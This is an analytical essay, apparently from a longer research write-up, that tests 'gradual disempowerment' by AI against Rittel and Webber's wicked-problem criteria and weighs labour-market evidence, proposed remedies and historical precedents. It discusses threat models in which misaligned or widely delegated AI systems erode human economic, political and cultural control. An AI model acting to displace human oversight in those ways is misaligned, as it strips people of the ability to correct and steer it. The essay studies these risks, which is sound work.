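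Some of these remedies conflict. Davidson sketches a scheme in which the state taxes AI, gives everyone a sum of money, and requires them to invest it and live on the returns. If the problem is concentrated ownership, this would solve much of it. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution by the state can shift the burden from one system to another. People who live on state payments lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the state gains leverage over them. Davidson's scheme is meant to avoid yearly payments, but people would still depend on the state to protect their investments.

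The discussion under Davidson's post shows how a proposed remedy can change the problem. It began with wages, but once someone proposed that people live on capital, they also needed to consider securities law and the reliability of the state. Kulveit replied that investors would struggle to hold a representative slice of an economy in radical change, and that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. Another commenter pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, and added that someone who loses her savings can live on her wages, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Rittel and Webber's planner moved from low income to therapists in much the same way.

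A statistical office could avoid choosing among the four descriptions by collecting all the data in the table. This would be sensible and not especially expensive for a national government. But the table covers only questions raised by remedies people have already thought of.

### A young problem or a wicked one

The obvious objection is that gradual disempowerment is too new for anyone to have agreed on a definition. Kulveit and colleagues introduced the concept in January 2025, although Davidson compares one version of it to an earlier scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. By contrast, people had been arguing about poverty for centuries when Rittel and Webber used it as their example. Four descriptions of gradual disempowerment in under two years may show only that researchers have just started studying it.

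One way to tell whether the problem is wicked or merely new is to see whether disagreement shrinks as definitions and evidence improve. If it is merely new, people who clarify their terms should find that they agree, or at least that they disagree about something research could settle. If it is wicked, clarifying one description should lead to another dispute about what the problem is. The test can mislead if researchers converge on a definition because it is easy to measure. If everyone adopted the definition used by Sharma and colleagues for that reason, the disagreement would disappear without anyone having learned more about the economy or the state.

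Some of the disagreement has narrowed. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit said the debate needed to specify "misalignment" better. If an aligned AI system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he thought the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment required neither misalignment nor power concentration. If alignment means carrying out what humanity would want after ideal reflection, he agreed that they do require misalignment. Davidson called this a useful clarification and said he still disagreed under the weaker meaning. Their remaining disagreement was about how likely an outcome was, which is a question of fact. Davidson also qualified his summary after one of Kulveit's co-authors objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as plausible as an AI-enabled coup.

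Later work has also built on the original description, and 80,000 Hours adopted its six claims. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the original description, also worked on the study by Sharma and colleagues, which describes the 2025 scenario as a more permanent, structural and pervasive form of disempowerment than the one it measures. The narrower definition is therefore better understood as complementing the original than as competing with it. Its authors expect teams of people and AI assistants to compete with unaided workers before autonomous AI systems do, so distorted judgement within those teams could be an early stage of the larger loss.

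Other disagreements have persisted or multiplied. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) keeps the idea of a permanent loss that requires no malice and no sudden jump in capabilities, but makes short-sighted policy the primary mechanism. On this account, advanced AI systems allocate resources to whatever is most salient, human deliberation starts to look slow and costly, and institutions remove it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers only military systems and still finds that researchers need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. If the concept were settling quickly, a field this narrow would probably have a working definition by now.

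People also disagree about who loses power. In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud argued that humanity could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what it was told. Four months later, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought said gradual changes could lead to rule by a small elite. Better forecasts could show which of these is more likely, but not whether humanity has kept its influence if a thousand people hold all of it, because that depends on whose influence ought to count.

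The record so far is short and comes from a small group of writers, some of whom work together. Much of the disagreement, especially the confusion over "alignment", seems to arise because the concept is new. The dispute about whose influence counts is probably permanent, but it is mainly a conflict of values, which Rittel and Webber cover in their third criterion.

### Why permanence matters to the definition

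On the loose reading, gradual disempowerment clearly meets the first criterion because people describe it in different ways. The same is true of street crime, so meeting the criterion this way doesn't distinguish disempowerment from an ordinary policy problem.

The strict reading is harder to satisfy because it requires that nobody could describe the problem fully without first knowing every conceivable solution. Rival definitions don't establish that. Better evidence is that most of the definitions call the loss permanent. To judge that people have lost their influence for good, someone has to know that no realistic remedy would restore it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that a claim of permanence needs evidence beyond what would establish a prolonged disruption. An estimate of $Q_{\text{agency}}$ likewise depends on which means of recovery the estimator has considered.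 A newly discovered remedy could turn what looked like a permanent loss into a temporary one, even if nothing else had changed.

A planner has to consider now how people might undo delegation to AI, because she is already deciding which kinds to allow and which to prevent. The dangerous kinds are those that people couldn't undo, so she can't fully describe what she is trying to prevent without knowing how people might undo them.

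She might escape this difficulty with a general proof of irreversibility. Mathematicians can prove that a problem has no solution without checking every candidate, and she could similarly argue that people without economic, political or cultural leverage cannot recover, whatever remedy they think of. Kulveit and colleagues offer something like this when they argue that losses in one system spread to the others. But *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that their scenario includes only feedback that reinforces the risk and none that hinders it. Organised resistance and open conflict hardly appear, although both have often changed how societies adopted a technology. Because the argument barely considers these responses, it can't yet replace checking remedies one by one.

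Gradual disempowerment therefore meets the first criterion on the strict reading too, though a convincing general argument that it is irreversible would change that verdict. Meeting this criterion also moderately distinguishes it from other problems. A city can count robberies before anyone knows how to prevent them, and finding a solution later wouldn't change which acts counted as robberies. Planners can likewise count lost jobs and delegated decisions, but to say which of those losses amount to disempowerment, they need to know what people could still do about them.

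## Higher-level causes and competing explanations

Rittel and Webber's eighth criterion is that every wicked problem can be considered a symptom of another problem, which makes it hard to know how far back to trace its causes. Their ninth is that people can explain a wicked problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy.

### The regress from symptoms to causes

A planner tries to solve a problem by removing its cause, but Rittel and Webber pointed out that removing the cause is a new problem with a cause of its own. Street crime might be a symptom of poor opportunity, for example, and poor opportunity a symptom of a weak economy. They held that there is "nothing like a natural level of a wicked problem", so the planner cannot decide by logic where to stop. In practice, the level depends on how confident the planner feels.

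Higher-level problems are broader and harder to act on, but a planner who works on a lower-level one may only cure symptoms. Rittel and Webber therefore advised settling the problem at as high a level as possible. They expected most people in an organisation to focus on lower-level problems instead. They wrote that a police chief asked what is wrong with the police will probably request better equipment.

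Rittel and Webber also warned that solving a problem at too low a level can make the higher-level problem harder to solve. When an office computerises an administrative process, its costs may fall and the work may get easier, but the office becomes harder to reorganise because a smoothly running system reinforces the existing structure and raises the cost of changing it. The people who control the information also gain power, which they may use to resist changes to their own roles.

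AI could have the same effect on a larger scale. A ministry that hands benefit claims to an AI system might process them faster and more accurately. If the ministry later wanted officials to decide claims again, it would have to recruit and train them, because nobody there would still know how to do the work.

### Competition, misaligned AI and short-sighted policy

Kulveit and colleagues trace much of the loss of human influence to competition. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that let AI systems choose investments and suppliers. An AI system can be copied for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make people less competitive even before AI could do the work. If competition is the cause, requiring a person to approve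 each decision treats a symptom, because firms still have a reason to evade the rule.

Misaligned AI is another possible higher-level cause. If the systems that run firms and agencies pursue something other than what people want, the remedy is mainly technical. But companies and governments build the most capable systems, and Kulveit argues that this shapes what the systems are aligned to. By the time anyone builds a superintelligent system, weaker AI may already have reduced people's role in those institutions. Misalignment would then be partly a symptom of disempowerment as well as a cause of it, so tracing the causes upwards could lead back to disempowerment.

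*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that short-sighted policy is the root cause. Institutions that work on prevention lose their experts to visible crises. According to the paper, common safeguards, such as registers through which people can contest automated decisions, treat only symptoms because they depend on the same expertise. In its simulation, human capacity falls too far to recover within 15 to 20 years without such safeguards and within 25 to 35 years with them.

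Those figures follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real institutions, so they can't establish that short-sightedness is the root cause. Even if the figures were right, treating the symptoms would give people roughly another decade to work on a higher-level problem.

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, blames slow wage growth on policy decisions that gave employers too much power over workers, and argues that technology had little to do with it. Its preferred "AI policy" is to strengthen workers' bargaining position. This may explain past wages well, but the policy would be a limited remedy for disempowerment, because workers can only bargain with an employer who needs them.

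### When state payments replace wages

Redistribution could solve a lower-level problem while leaving a higher-level one in place. Suppose a hypothetical country has a flat 30 per cent tax on all income, and its workers own no capital. AI doubles output but cuts total wages by two thirds, and the state makes up the workers' losses.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
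| Other income | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from other income | 12 | 54 |
| State payments to workers | 0 | 28 |
| Workers' income after tax and payments | 42 | 42 |
| Revenue left for other public spending | 30 | 32 |

The policy works by ordinary measures, since workers have as much to spend as before and the state has slightly more left for everything else. But the share of the state's revenue that comes from wages has fallen from 60 per cent to 10 per cent, and the state now provides two thirds of workers' income. If workers went on strike in protest, the state would lose little of its revenue, where it would once have lost most of it, and it could ruin them by stopping the payments.

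Kulveit and colleagues warn about this loss of leverage and point out that growth and apparent prosperity could hide it. A government that judged the policy by household income would not notice the loss.

However, workers lose leverage because their wages fall, not because they receive the payments. Without the payments, they would be poor as well. Redistribution makes the higher-level problem harder only if it has some further effect, as computerisation did in the 1973 example. For instance, comfortable people might stop pressing for a share in ownership, or the officials who run the payments might gain power over those who receive them.

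Neither effect is certain. In many countries, pensioners already live largely on state payments, and politicians are often afraid to cut those payments. But those states still need workers, officials and soldiers, most of whom expect to draw a pension themselves. The political strength of pensioners is therefore weak evidence about a state that needs hardly anybody.

Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, would put full employment ahead of cash payments. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that he wants to spend revenue from AI-driven productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. These jobs would preserve some of workers' leverage, because people would notice a strike by carers or teachers. They would do less to restore workers' leverage as taxpayers. If the state pays their wages out of taxes on AI, taxing those wages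 only returns some of the state's own money.

### Shell games

Kulveit calls a pattern in his conversations about gradual disempowerment a "shell game", after the trick in which the pea always turns out to be under another shell. When he argues that automation will reduce people's economic power, others often reply that the state will redistribute income. When he explains why the state might become less responsive, they say that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it. When he turns to culture, they suggest that economics or government may have a solution.

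Each reply is reasonable on its own, but it assumes that another system will keep working normally when all of them are becoming less dependent on people. Kulveit found this pattern especially common among people who specialise in one of the systems. Unlike Rittel and Webber's police chief, who looked for the problem below his own level, these specialists look for the solution in somebody else's field.

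Kulveit acknowledges that this is one researcher's impression of his own conversations, and he had an argument to defend in them. Pointing to another system isn't always an evasion. An economist who expects the state to redistribute income may be right, but she needs to explain why the state would still do so once it no longer depended on the people receiving the money.

### Whether competition is the natural level

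Gradual disempowerment would not meet the eighth criterion on the strict reading if planners had a good reason to stop at one level of cause. Competition is the best candidate for that level. It seems to explain why a firm would adopt AI that its managers feared, why a government would hesitate to regulate, and why short-sighted choices would survive. If every remedy that left competition alone were bound to fail, planners would know to intervene there.

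But competition favours whatever is cheapest or most effective under the existing rules, so whether it favours AI depends partly on those rules. In most rich countries, firms compete hard without employing children, because the law forbids all of them to do it. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers of people face minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems carry few such costs. A government could narrow that difference without ending competition, although firms might move abroad. So a planner has at least one promising place to intervene below the level of competition.

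Competition also has higher-level causes. Firms and states compete in dangerous ways partly because they don't trust one another and no authority above them can enforce a truce. A planner could reasonably treat either the distrust or the lack of an authority as the real problem. Ending competition would not be enough, because a single world government that ran on AI would have no rivals but still wouldn't need its citizens' work or taxes. Competition helps explain why institutions would stop relying on people, but once they had stopped, they could neglect people even without competitive pressure.

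Gradual disempowerment therefore meets the eighth criterion on the strict reading. A planner may still have good reasons for choosing a level, such as which laws she can change, but those reasons depend on her position. A competition regulator and an AI developer could both have good reasons for choosing different levels.

Street crime also has a regress of causes, so the regress doesn't set gradual disempowerment apart. The danger of succeeding at too low a level sets it apart moderately. A city that reduces robberies by hiring more police can usually still deal with poverty later. But a country that keeps its people comfortable while they lose their leverage may lose its ability to deal with the higher-level problem, because that ability is part of what its people are losing. The evidence for this danger so far consists of arguments and analogies, since no country has replaced most wages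 with taxes on AI.

### Rescuing an explanation

Rittel and Webber based their ninth criterion on a difference between how people treat evidence in science and in policy disputes. In science, as they described it, researchers predict that an effect will occur under certain conditions and reject their hypothesis if it does not. In policy disputes, people can also deny that the effect is missing or blame its absence on something else.

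Rittel and Webber give the example of a city that blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more. Arrests rise, but so do offences, slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Supporters of the policy can say that crime would otherwise have risen faster, that an unusual number of criminals moved in, or that it is too early to tell. They can also point to the arrests and say the policy worked. Rittel and Webber concluded that the choice of explanation is logically arbitrary, and that people pick the one that suits their intentions and the actions open to them.

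Scientists also rescue hypotheses from conflicting evidence. When Uranus deviated from its predicted orbit, astronomers in the 1840s kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet to explain the discrepancy. This was reasonable because they could look for the planet, and they found Neptune in 1846. The ninth criterion is therefore a serious obstacle only when nobody can check the explanations used to rescue a hypothesis.

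### The missing white-collar jobs

A dispute about American office work provides a test. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The decline came mostly from employers no longer hiring, rather than from layoffs.

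The report's subtitle, as listed on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page, begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers". The researchers are more cautious about why the jobs are missing, and say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

Even the size of the gap depends on which years set the trend. The figure of 1.5 million comes from extending the 2005–2019 growth trend. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gave 2.3 million, based on hiring in 2010–2019. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* gave 3 million, based on growth in 2015–2019, apparently for a somewhat broader group of industries.

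Levanon uses his trend to argue against the over-hiring explanation. Employment in the industries he examines had only just returned to the trend by late 2022, and the information sector, the closest to "tech", accounts for less than a tenth of the shortfall. But a flatter trend starting from the same point in 2019 would put late-2022 employment above the trend, which would look like over-hiring. The choice of trend affects both the estimated shortfall and which explanation seems plausible.

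Researchers have tried to separate the causes by comparing jobs that AI could affect with jobs that it mostly could not. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for millions of American workers and finds no widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

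Critics offered other explanations. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, and Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI diagnosis flawed. A central difficulty, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), is that the jobs most exposed to AI also tend to be sensitive to the wider economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the pattern remains after controlling for interest rates and remote work. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors accept that interest rates affect overall employment but doubt that rates explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring.

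The most direct challenge concerns timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to claim benefits. In AI-exposed occupations, that risk began rising in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. AI exposure seemed to have a large effect after the release when the model left out interest rates, but the effect was no longer significant once the model allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently.

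AI could still be the cause if employers cut back early because they expected it to improve, but Frank and colleagues found that this explanation fits the later data poorly, since the risk did not keep worsening as AI spread. Because unemployment claims miss many graduates who have never had a job, the researchers also examined over ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and those gaps also opened before ChatGPT was released.

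In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with that of older graduates or of young workers without degrees. Discouraged graduates could have stopped looking for work and dropped out of the figures, so Fairlie and Wu also counted people who said they wanted a job, and still found no significant increase. A defender of the AI explanation can still argue that the effects will come later, and Fairlie and Wu themselves suggest that 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show.

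### How far causal methods can settle the dispute

These studies support Arrhenius and Roussos's objection that Rittel and Webber underestimated social science. The researchers haven't agreed on a cause, but they have tested several of the explanations that Rittel and Webber, in 1973, thought people could freely use to save a hypothesis from contrary evidence. They have also narrowed the main dispute to young workers and hiring, and few of them now need to argue about whether AI has already caused mass unemployment.

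Better data could narrow it further. Most of the studies use exposure scores, which record what AI could do in an occupation. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a credible test needs records of how much firms or workers actually use AI, from before and after they adopted it. The published indices of AI activity are ratios, and *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) proves that an analyst who has only such a ratio and an employment figure can't identify AI's effect, whatever its size, because the estimate could be positive or negative when the true effect is zero.

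With Danish data, researchers can begin to estimate how much each competing cause contributes to job losses instead of choosing between them. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11 per cent further below trend than at firms without AI. The whole gap came from reduced hiring at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. AI-exposed industries as a whole also lost jobs, but adoption accounted for only about a quarter of that loss.

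*We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) found the opposite effect in America. It used spending data from the finance company Ramp on more than 21,000 firms, and found that AI adopters' headcount grew by about 10 per cent over two years. All of the growth came from firms that spent heavily on AI. Adopters were already growing faster than other firms and were more likely to have venture capital, so AI may not explain all of the growth. The Danish and American results could both be right for the firms they cover, which researchers could test by comparing similar firms in the two countries.

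Rittel and Webber were partly right about motives. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), RAISE US has the backing of two dozen companies and philanthropies and aims to help workers train for an AI economy. An organisation with that aim has more use for an explanation based on AI than for one based on interest rates, which only a central bank could act on. But its researchers volunteered the rival causes. Motives and institutions also predict researchers' conclusions less well than one might expect. Frank and two of his co-authors are affiliated with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, and they reached a very different conclusion from his.

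The explanation also doesn't fully determine the remedy. If interest rates are to blame, retraining workers for an AI economy is probably the wrong response. But people who agree that AI is the cause can choose between retraining, Sperling's public jobs and cash payments.

Causal methods compare people or firms that a change affected with others that it did not, which limits them more for studying disempowerment than for studying jobs. If AI weakened the bargaining position of every worker in Denmark, including those at firms without AI, a comparison between firms would miss much of the effect. If the loss of influence became global, researchers would have no unaffected society to use for comparison. They could still study parts of it, such as hiring, tax revenue or the use of AI in government. Countries will also probably adopt AI at different speeds for some time, which would allow some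 comparisons between them.

Gradual disempowerment therefore meets the ninth criterion only on the loose reading. People explain it in several ways, but street crime has at least as many rival explanations, so the fit doesn't distinguish the two problems. Where evidence exists, researchers have been able to test the explanations of disempowerment against one another. They could lose that ability if AI spread so evenly that the differences between firms and countries disappeared, so they have a reason to collect adoption data while those differences exist.

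## The range of remedies and the use of precedents

A planner who has settled on an explanation still has to choose a remedy. If the sixth criterion holds, she can't list all the possible remedies. If the seventh holds, her problem is essentially unique, so she can't safely reuse a remedy that worked elsewhere.

### An open list with no rulebook

Chess has a finite set of rules that covers every situation, and mathematics has an explicit set of permitted operations. Rittel and Webber argued that in social policy, no test can prove that a planner has considered every solution. Many solutions never occur to anyone, and only the planner's own judgement can tell her whether to keep looking. Their suggestions for reducing street crime included disarming the police, repealing the law against car theft, giving would-be thieves free loot and shooting all criminals. Some of these are deliberately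 absurd, but they held that nobody had written down which moves were permissible. They thought a plan's feasibility depends on realistic judgement, a willingness to consider exotic ideas, and enough trust between planner and public for people to agree to try it.

Rittel and Webber overstated the contrast between wicked and tame problems. Some remedies for wicked problems are ruled out, since constitutions and courts forbid a city to shoot all its criminals. And a mathematician starting on an open problem, which they would call tame, has no list of every approach that might work. But she will recognise a proof once she has one, and the lack of a complete list of options does most harm when people can't recognise a good one.

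Rittel and Webber also mentioned planners who find no solution because they have described the problem with contradictory requirements. A government could easily make this mistake with gradual disempowerment. It might want AI to do all the work it can do more cheaply than people, but want firms and agencies to keep depending on people's work. No remedy can fully achieve both, so the government would have to give up some output or find a basis for human influence other than the need for people's work.

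### Four families of response

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible responses into four families. The first is measurement, which would track AI's share of GDP, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand it. The second limits AI's influence, for instance by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, or taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation. The third strengthens human influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that can argue for a person's interests at the pace of other AI systems. The fourth, system-wide alignment, would keep a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems serving human ends.

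Kulveit and colleagues think a robust response needs progress in all four, but only the second and third contain remedies in the usual sense. Measurement would show how much influence people had lost but would not restore any of it. System-wide alignment is still a research programme, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a compelling picture of what success would look like.

The two families that contain remedies also have weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because each limit gives up some of the value AI could produce, and the more value a limit gives up, the more firms gain by evading it. A country that was alone in imposing strict limits might also fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the states where people had the least influence. More democracy might not help much either, because a direct democracy would respond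 more closely both to voters and to whatever had shaped their opinions.

"Gradual Disempowerment" concludes that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, though it holds that people can still intervene. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud, a co-author, said that nobody really opposes better institutions, but that progress on them is much harder than on standard AI safety research. He thinks people have neglected the narrower task of designing institutions that use language models as a tool.

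### Two proposals from 2026

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that providers bill for when customers use language models. At a rate of 10 per cent, a provider would owe 10 cents in tax for every $1 it billed. The revenue would go to the customer's country, so a country with no AI companies could still collect it. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt.

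AI companies could under-report their tokens, so their cloud computing suppliers would check the count in up to three stages. The suppliers would first compare the reported usage with their own logs. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate for the type of model, an idea taken from Norway's taxation of oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model had generated its output. Irwin, Wu and Barez acknowledge that the first two stages are unsolved technical problems. A firm that ran an open model on its own machines would have no cloud supplier to check it.

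The token tax seems better suited to raising revenue than to protecting jobs. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would apparently owe nothing, because it would be using tokens as a business input. Irwin, Wu and Barez prefer their proposal to a tax on computation because a provider that halved the computation needed to write the same text would halve its computation tax. But a token tax set as a percentage of the price would shrink too, if competition forced the provider to pass its savings on to customers. The familiar objection to redistribution also applies, since the revenue wouldn't give a government any new reason to listen to its citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez want governments to pass the tax while governments still have an incentive to look after people.

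The second proposal concerns culture. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people may not notice losing influence over culture, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge the loss. The proposed framework has four tiers, and the first is an index of human influence:

$$I = w_p\pi_p + w_s\pi_s + w_r\pi_r + w_d\pi_d.$$

The first three components measure people's share in producing culture ($\pi_p$), in selecting what others see ($\pi_s$) and in social interaction ($\pi_r$). The fourth ($\pi_d$) compares the diversity of AI output with that of human output. Each component ranges from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. If people spent three hours with one another for every hour with AI companions, $\pi_r$ would be 0.75.

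In the second tier, assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for cultural minorities, would set the weights and issue binding mandates. Regulators would turn the mandates into rules for AI products, and an international body would coordinate them. Rules for AI companions might require disclosure that the companion is artificial, ban deceptive signs of intimacy and limit designs that exploit loneliness. Assemblies working on 18-month cycles couldn't keep up with AI developers, so any new class of cultural application would need approval before release.

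Prior approval is probably the most valuable part of the framework, because people could decide about an application before it had changed what they wanted. The index is less suited to a gradual problem. A large enough fall in any component within 12 months would trigger a mandatory review. If the trigger were five percentage points, a fall of four points a year would never set it off, though it would total 40 points in a decade. The framework's separate warning levels would have to catch this slow decline. Sahoo concedes that a community might freely choose more AI-made culture, and sees no clear way to resolve that tension.

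### Whether an open list is an obstacle

Planners have many possible remedies, and research could add more but could never show that the list was complete. Nor has anyone settled which remedies are permissible, such as whether a state may bar AI systems from owning property or let an assembly decide what kinds of AI friend people may have. Existing law resolves some of these questions. For example, Sahoo's mandates would be subject to judicial review to protect fundamental rights.

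The list of possible remedies for street crime is also open-ended, yet cities have reduced crime without completing it. A planner needs only one adequate remedy. When Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible plan, they are describing a shortage of good options, which a complete list of bad ones wouldn't fix. An open-ended list may even be an advantage, because AI keeps making new remedies possible, such as giving citizens AI delegates, which no earlier government could have done.

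Overlooking a good remedy does more harm in this case. A city can adopt a burglary prevention measure ten years after overlooking it, but a country that overlooks a good way to preserve human influence may find that its people no longer have enough influence to adopt it. This harm arises because the loss is hard to reverse, and it would exist even if the list of possible remedies were short. Gradual disempowerment therefore meets the sixth criterion on the strict reading, but so do most policy problems, so meeting it barely distinguishes gradual disempowerment from them.

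### What "essentially unique" means

Rittel and Webber called every wicked problem "essentially unique", meaning that however many similarities a planner finds between two problems, there might always be one more difference that outweighs them all. She therefore can't count on shortening her search by copying what worked on a similar problem. A student who recognises the type of an equation knows which techniques will solve it, but planners have no such types to rely on. Rittel and Webber thought that part of a planner's skill was "the art of not knowing too early which type of solution to apply".

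Taken literally, this standard is too easy to meet, because nobody can rule out an unnoticed difference. A stricter test would require someone to name the difference and show that it removes the reason the earlier remedy worked. Writers on gradual disempowerment mostly rely on three precedents: states that depend on oil revenue, landowners in the industrial revolution, and earlier waves of automation.

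### States that live on oil

A rentier state, which relies on oil or similar income, closely resembles a state funded by taxes on AI, since both could cover their spending even if their citizens produced very little. Irwin, Wu and Barez write that most citizens of rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, and that a core reason is that these states have no incentive to look after them.

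At least for Oman, the evidence points the other way. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares it with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a single autocrat for decades afterward. Both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

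Eibl and Hertog argue that oil states become generous when their rulers feel threatened. Oman's rulers faced an organised left-wing movement that wanted to replace them, and they used public services to draw support away from it. Across a larger set of countries, oil states that faced such a movement had secondary-school enrolment about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil states that didn't. Separatist movements had no consistent effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil. The comparison depends on fairly few countries, and rebellions don't happen at random, but the main result held up under most of Eibl and Hertog's checks.

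This evidence is partly reassuring. A government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still provide for them, and Omanis kept their public services long after the left-wing movement disappeared in the late 1970s. But they received these services without gaining political influence. Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers to prefer welfare spending to political liberalisation because the spending leaves them in control, and they found that repression also increased after such threats. Oman is therefore closer to an example of relative disempowerment than to a counterexample.

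The important difference in an AI-funded state is that its rulers may have less reason to fear unrest. Repression is risky for a ruler partly because human soldiers and police may defect. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states predict and suppress unrest, and automated forces under a ruler's control wouldn't defect. Such a state might therefore lack the pressure that produced Oman's schools and clinics. Even among existing states, the pattern may not hold for other sources of income. When Eibl and Hertog looked at mineral revenue and foreign aid instead of oil, their main result disappeared, although those incomes are much smaller, so any effect would be harder to detect.

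The oil precedent still seems to offer one lesson about timing. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Kaznacheev (2026), in a paper on Alaska's oil fund and citizen dividends, sees an opportunity for new producers such as Argentina and Guyana to design better institutions before large revenues arrive. A government could likewise settle who has a claim on AI revenue while most voters still earn wages.

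### Landowners in the industrial revolution

Some people expect humans to keep control of an AI economy because humans will own it. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, replies that landed aristocrats once owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics, and still lost their dominance within one or two centuries of industrialisation. He gives five reasons:

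- The most valuable capital changed from land to things such as factories and railways.
- Landowners couldn't simply buy a share of everything, because most of the growth came from new firms.
- They couldn't charge industrialists the full value of a site, because the industrialists knew better what a factory there would earn.
- Their original holdings shrank as a share of a fast-growing economy.
- Investors usually have less control over a business than the people who manage it.

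The fourth reason is that repeated losses compound. If the original owners' share of the economy shrinks by a fraction $\ell$ in each round of investment, then after $n$ rounds they have $(1-\ell)^n$ of the share they started with. A loss of 1 per cent per round halves their share after about 69 rounds, and a loss of 10 per cent halves it within seven. Faster growth makes each round shorter. The owners may get much richer meanwhile, because a shrinking share of a growing economy can still be worth more each year.

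Records of what British peers left when they died fit this picture of people who stayed rich while losing ground. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that peers' average wealth peaked at over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century, more than a century after industrialisation began, and later fell to about £5 million. The average probably includes industrialists who were given titles, so it may overstate how well the old landed families did. The causes of the decline are disputed. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), a study of the hereditary peerage, reappraises older histories that blamed landed wealth, lavish living and contempt for commerce.

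The landowners lost their position to other people, who could own factories and enter politics. AI systems could accumulate wealth only if the law, or weak enforcement of it, let them. A ban on ownership by AI systems might therefore slow much of the process that Millidge describes. It would do less about his fifth reason, because a manager can control a business without owning it. A planner who wanted to spread shares in AI companies widely should also ask who would make those companies' decisions. The precedent doesn't show that the owners would end up poor. Duvenaud, who also uses it, admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how humans would fail to keep some small share forever.

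### Earlier automation

People who expect AI to create new jobs often point out that workers displaced by earlier machines eventually found other work. Irwin, Wu and Barez draw a warning from the same history. Between about 1790 and 1830, a period that economists call Engels' Pause, output per worker rose rapidly while real wages stagnated. Power looms replaced hand-weavers, who had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Irwin, Wu and Barez cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that new technology makes people broadly better off only if it increases what an additional worker can produce and workers can bargain for part of the increase.

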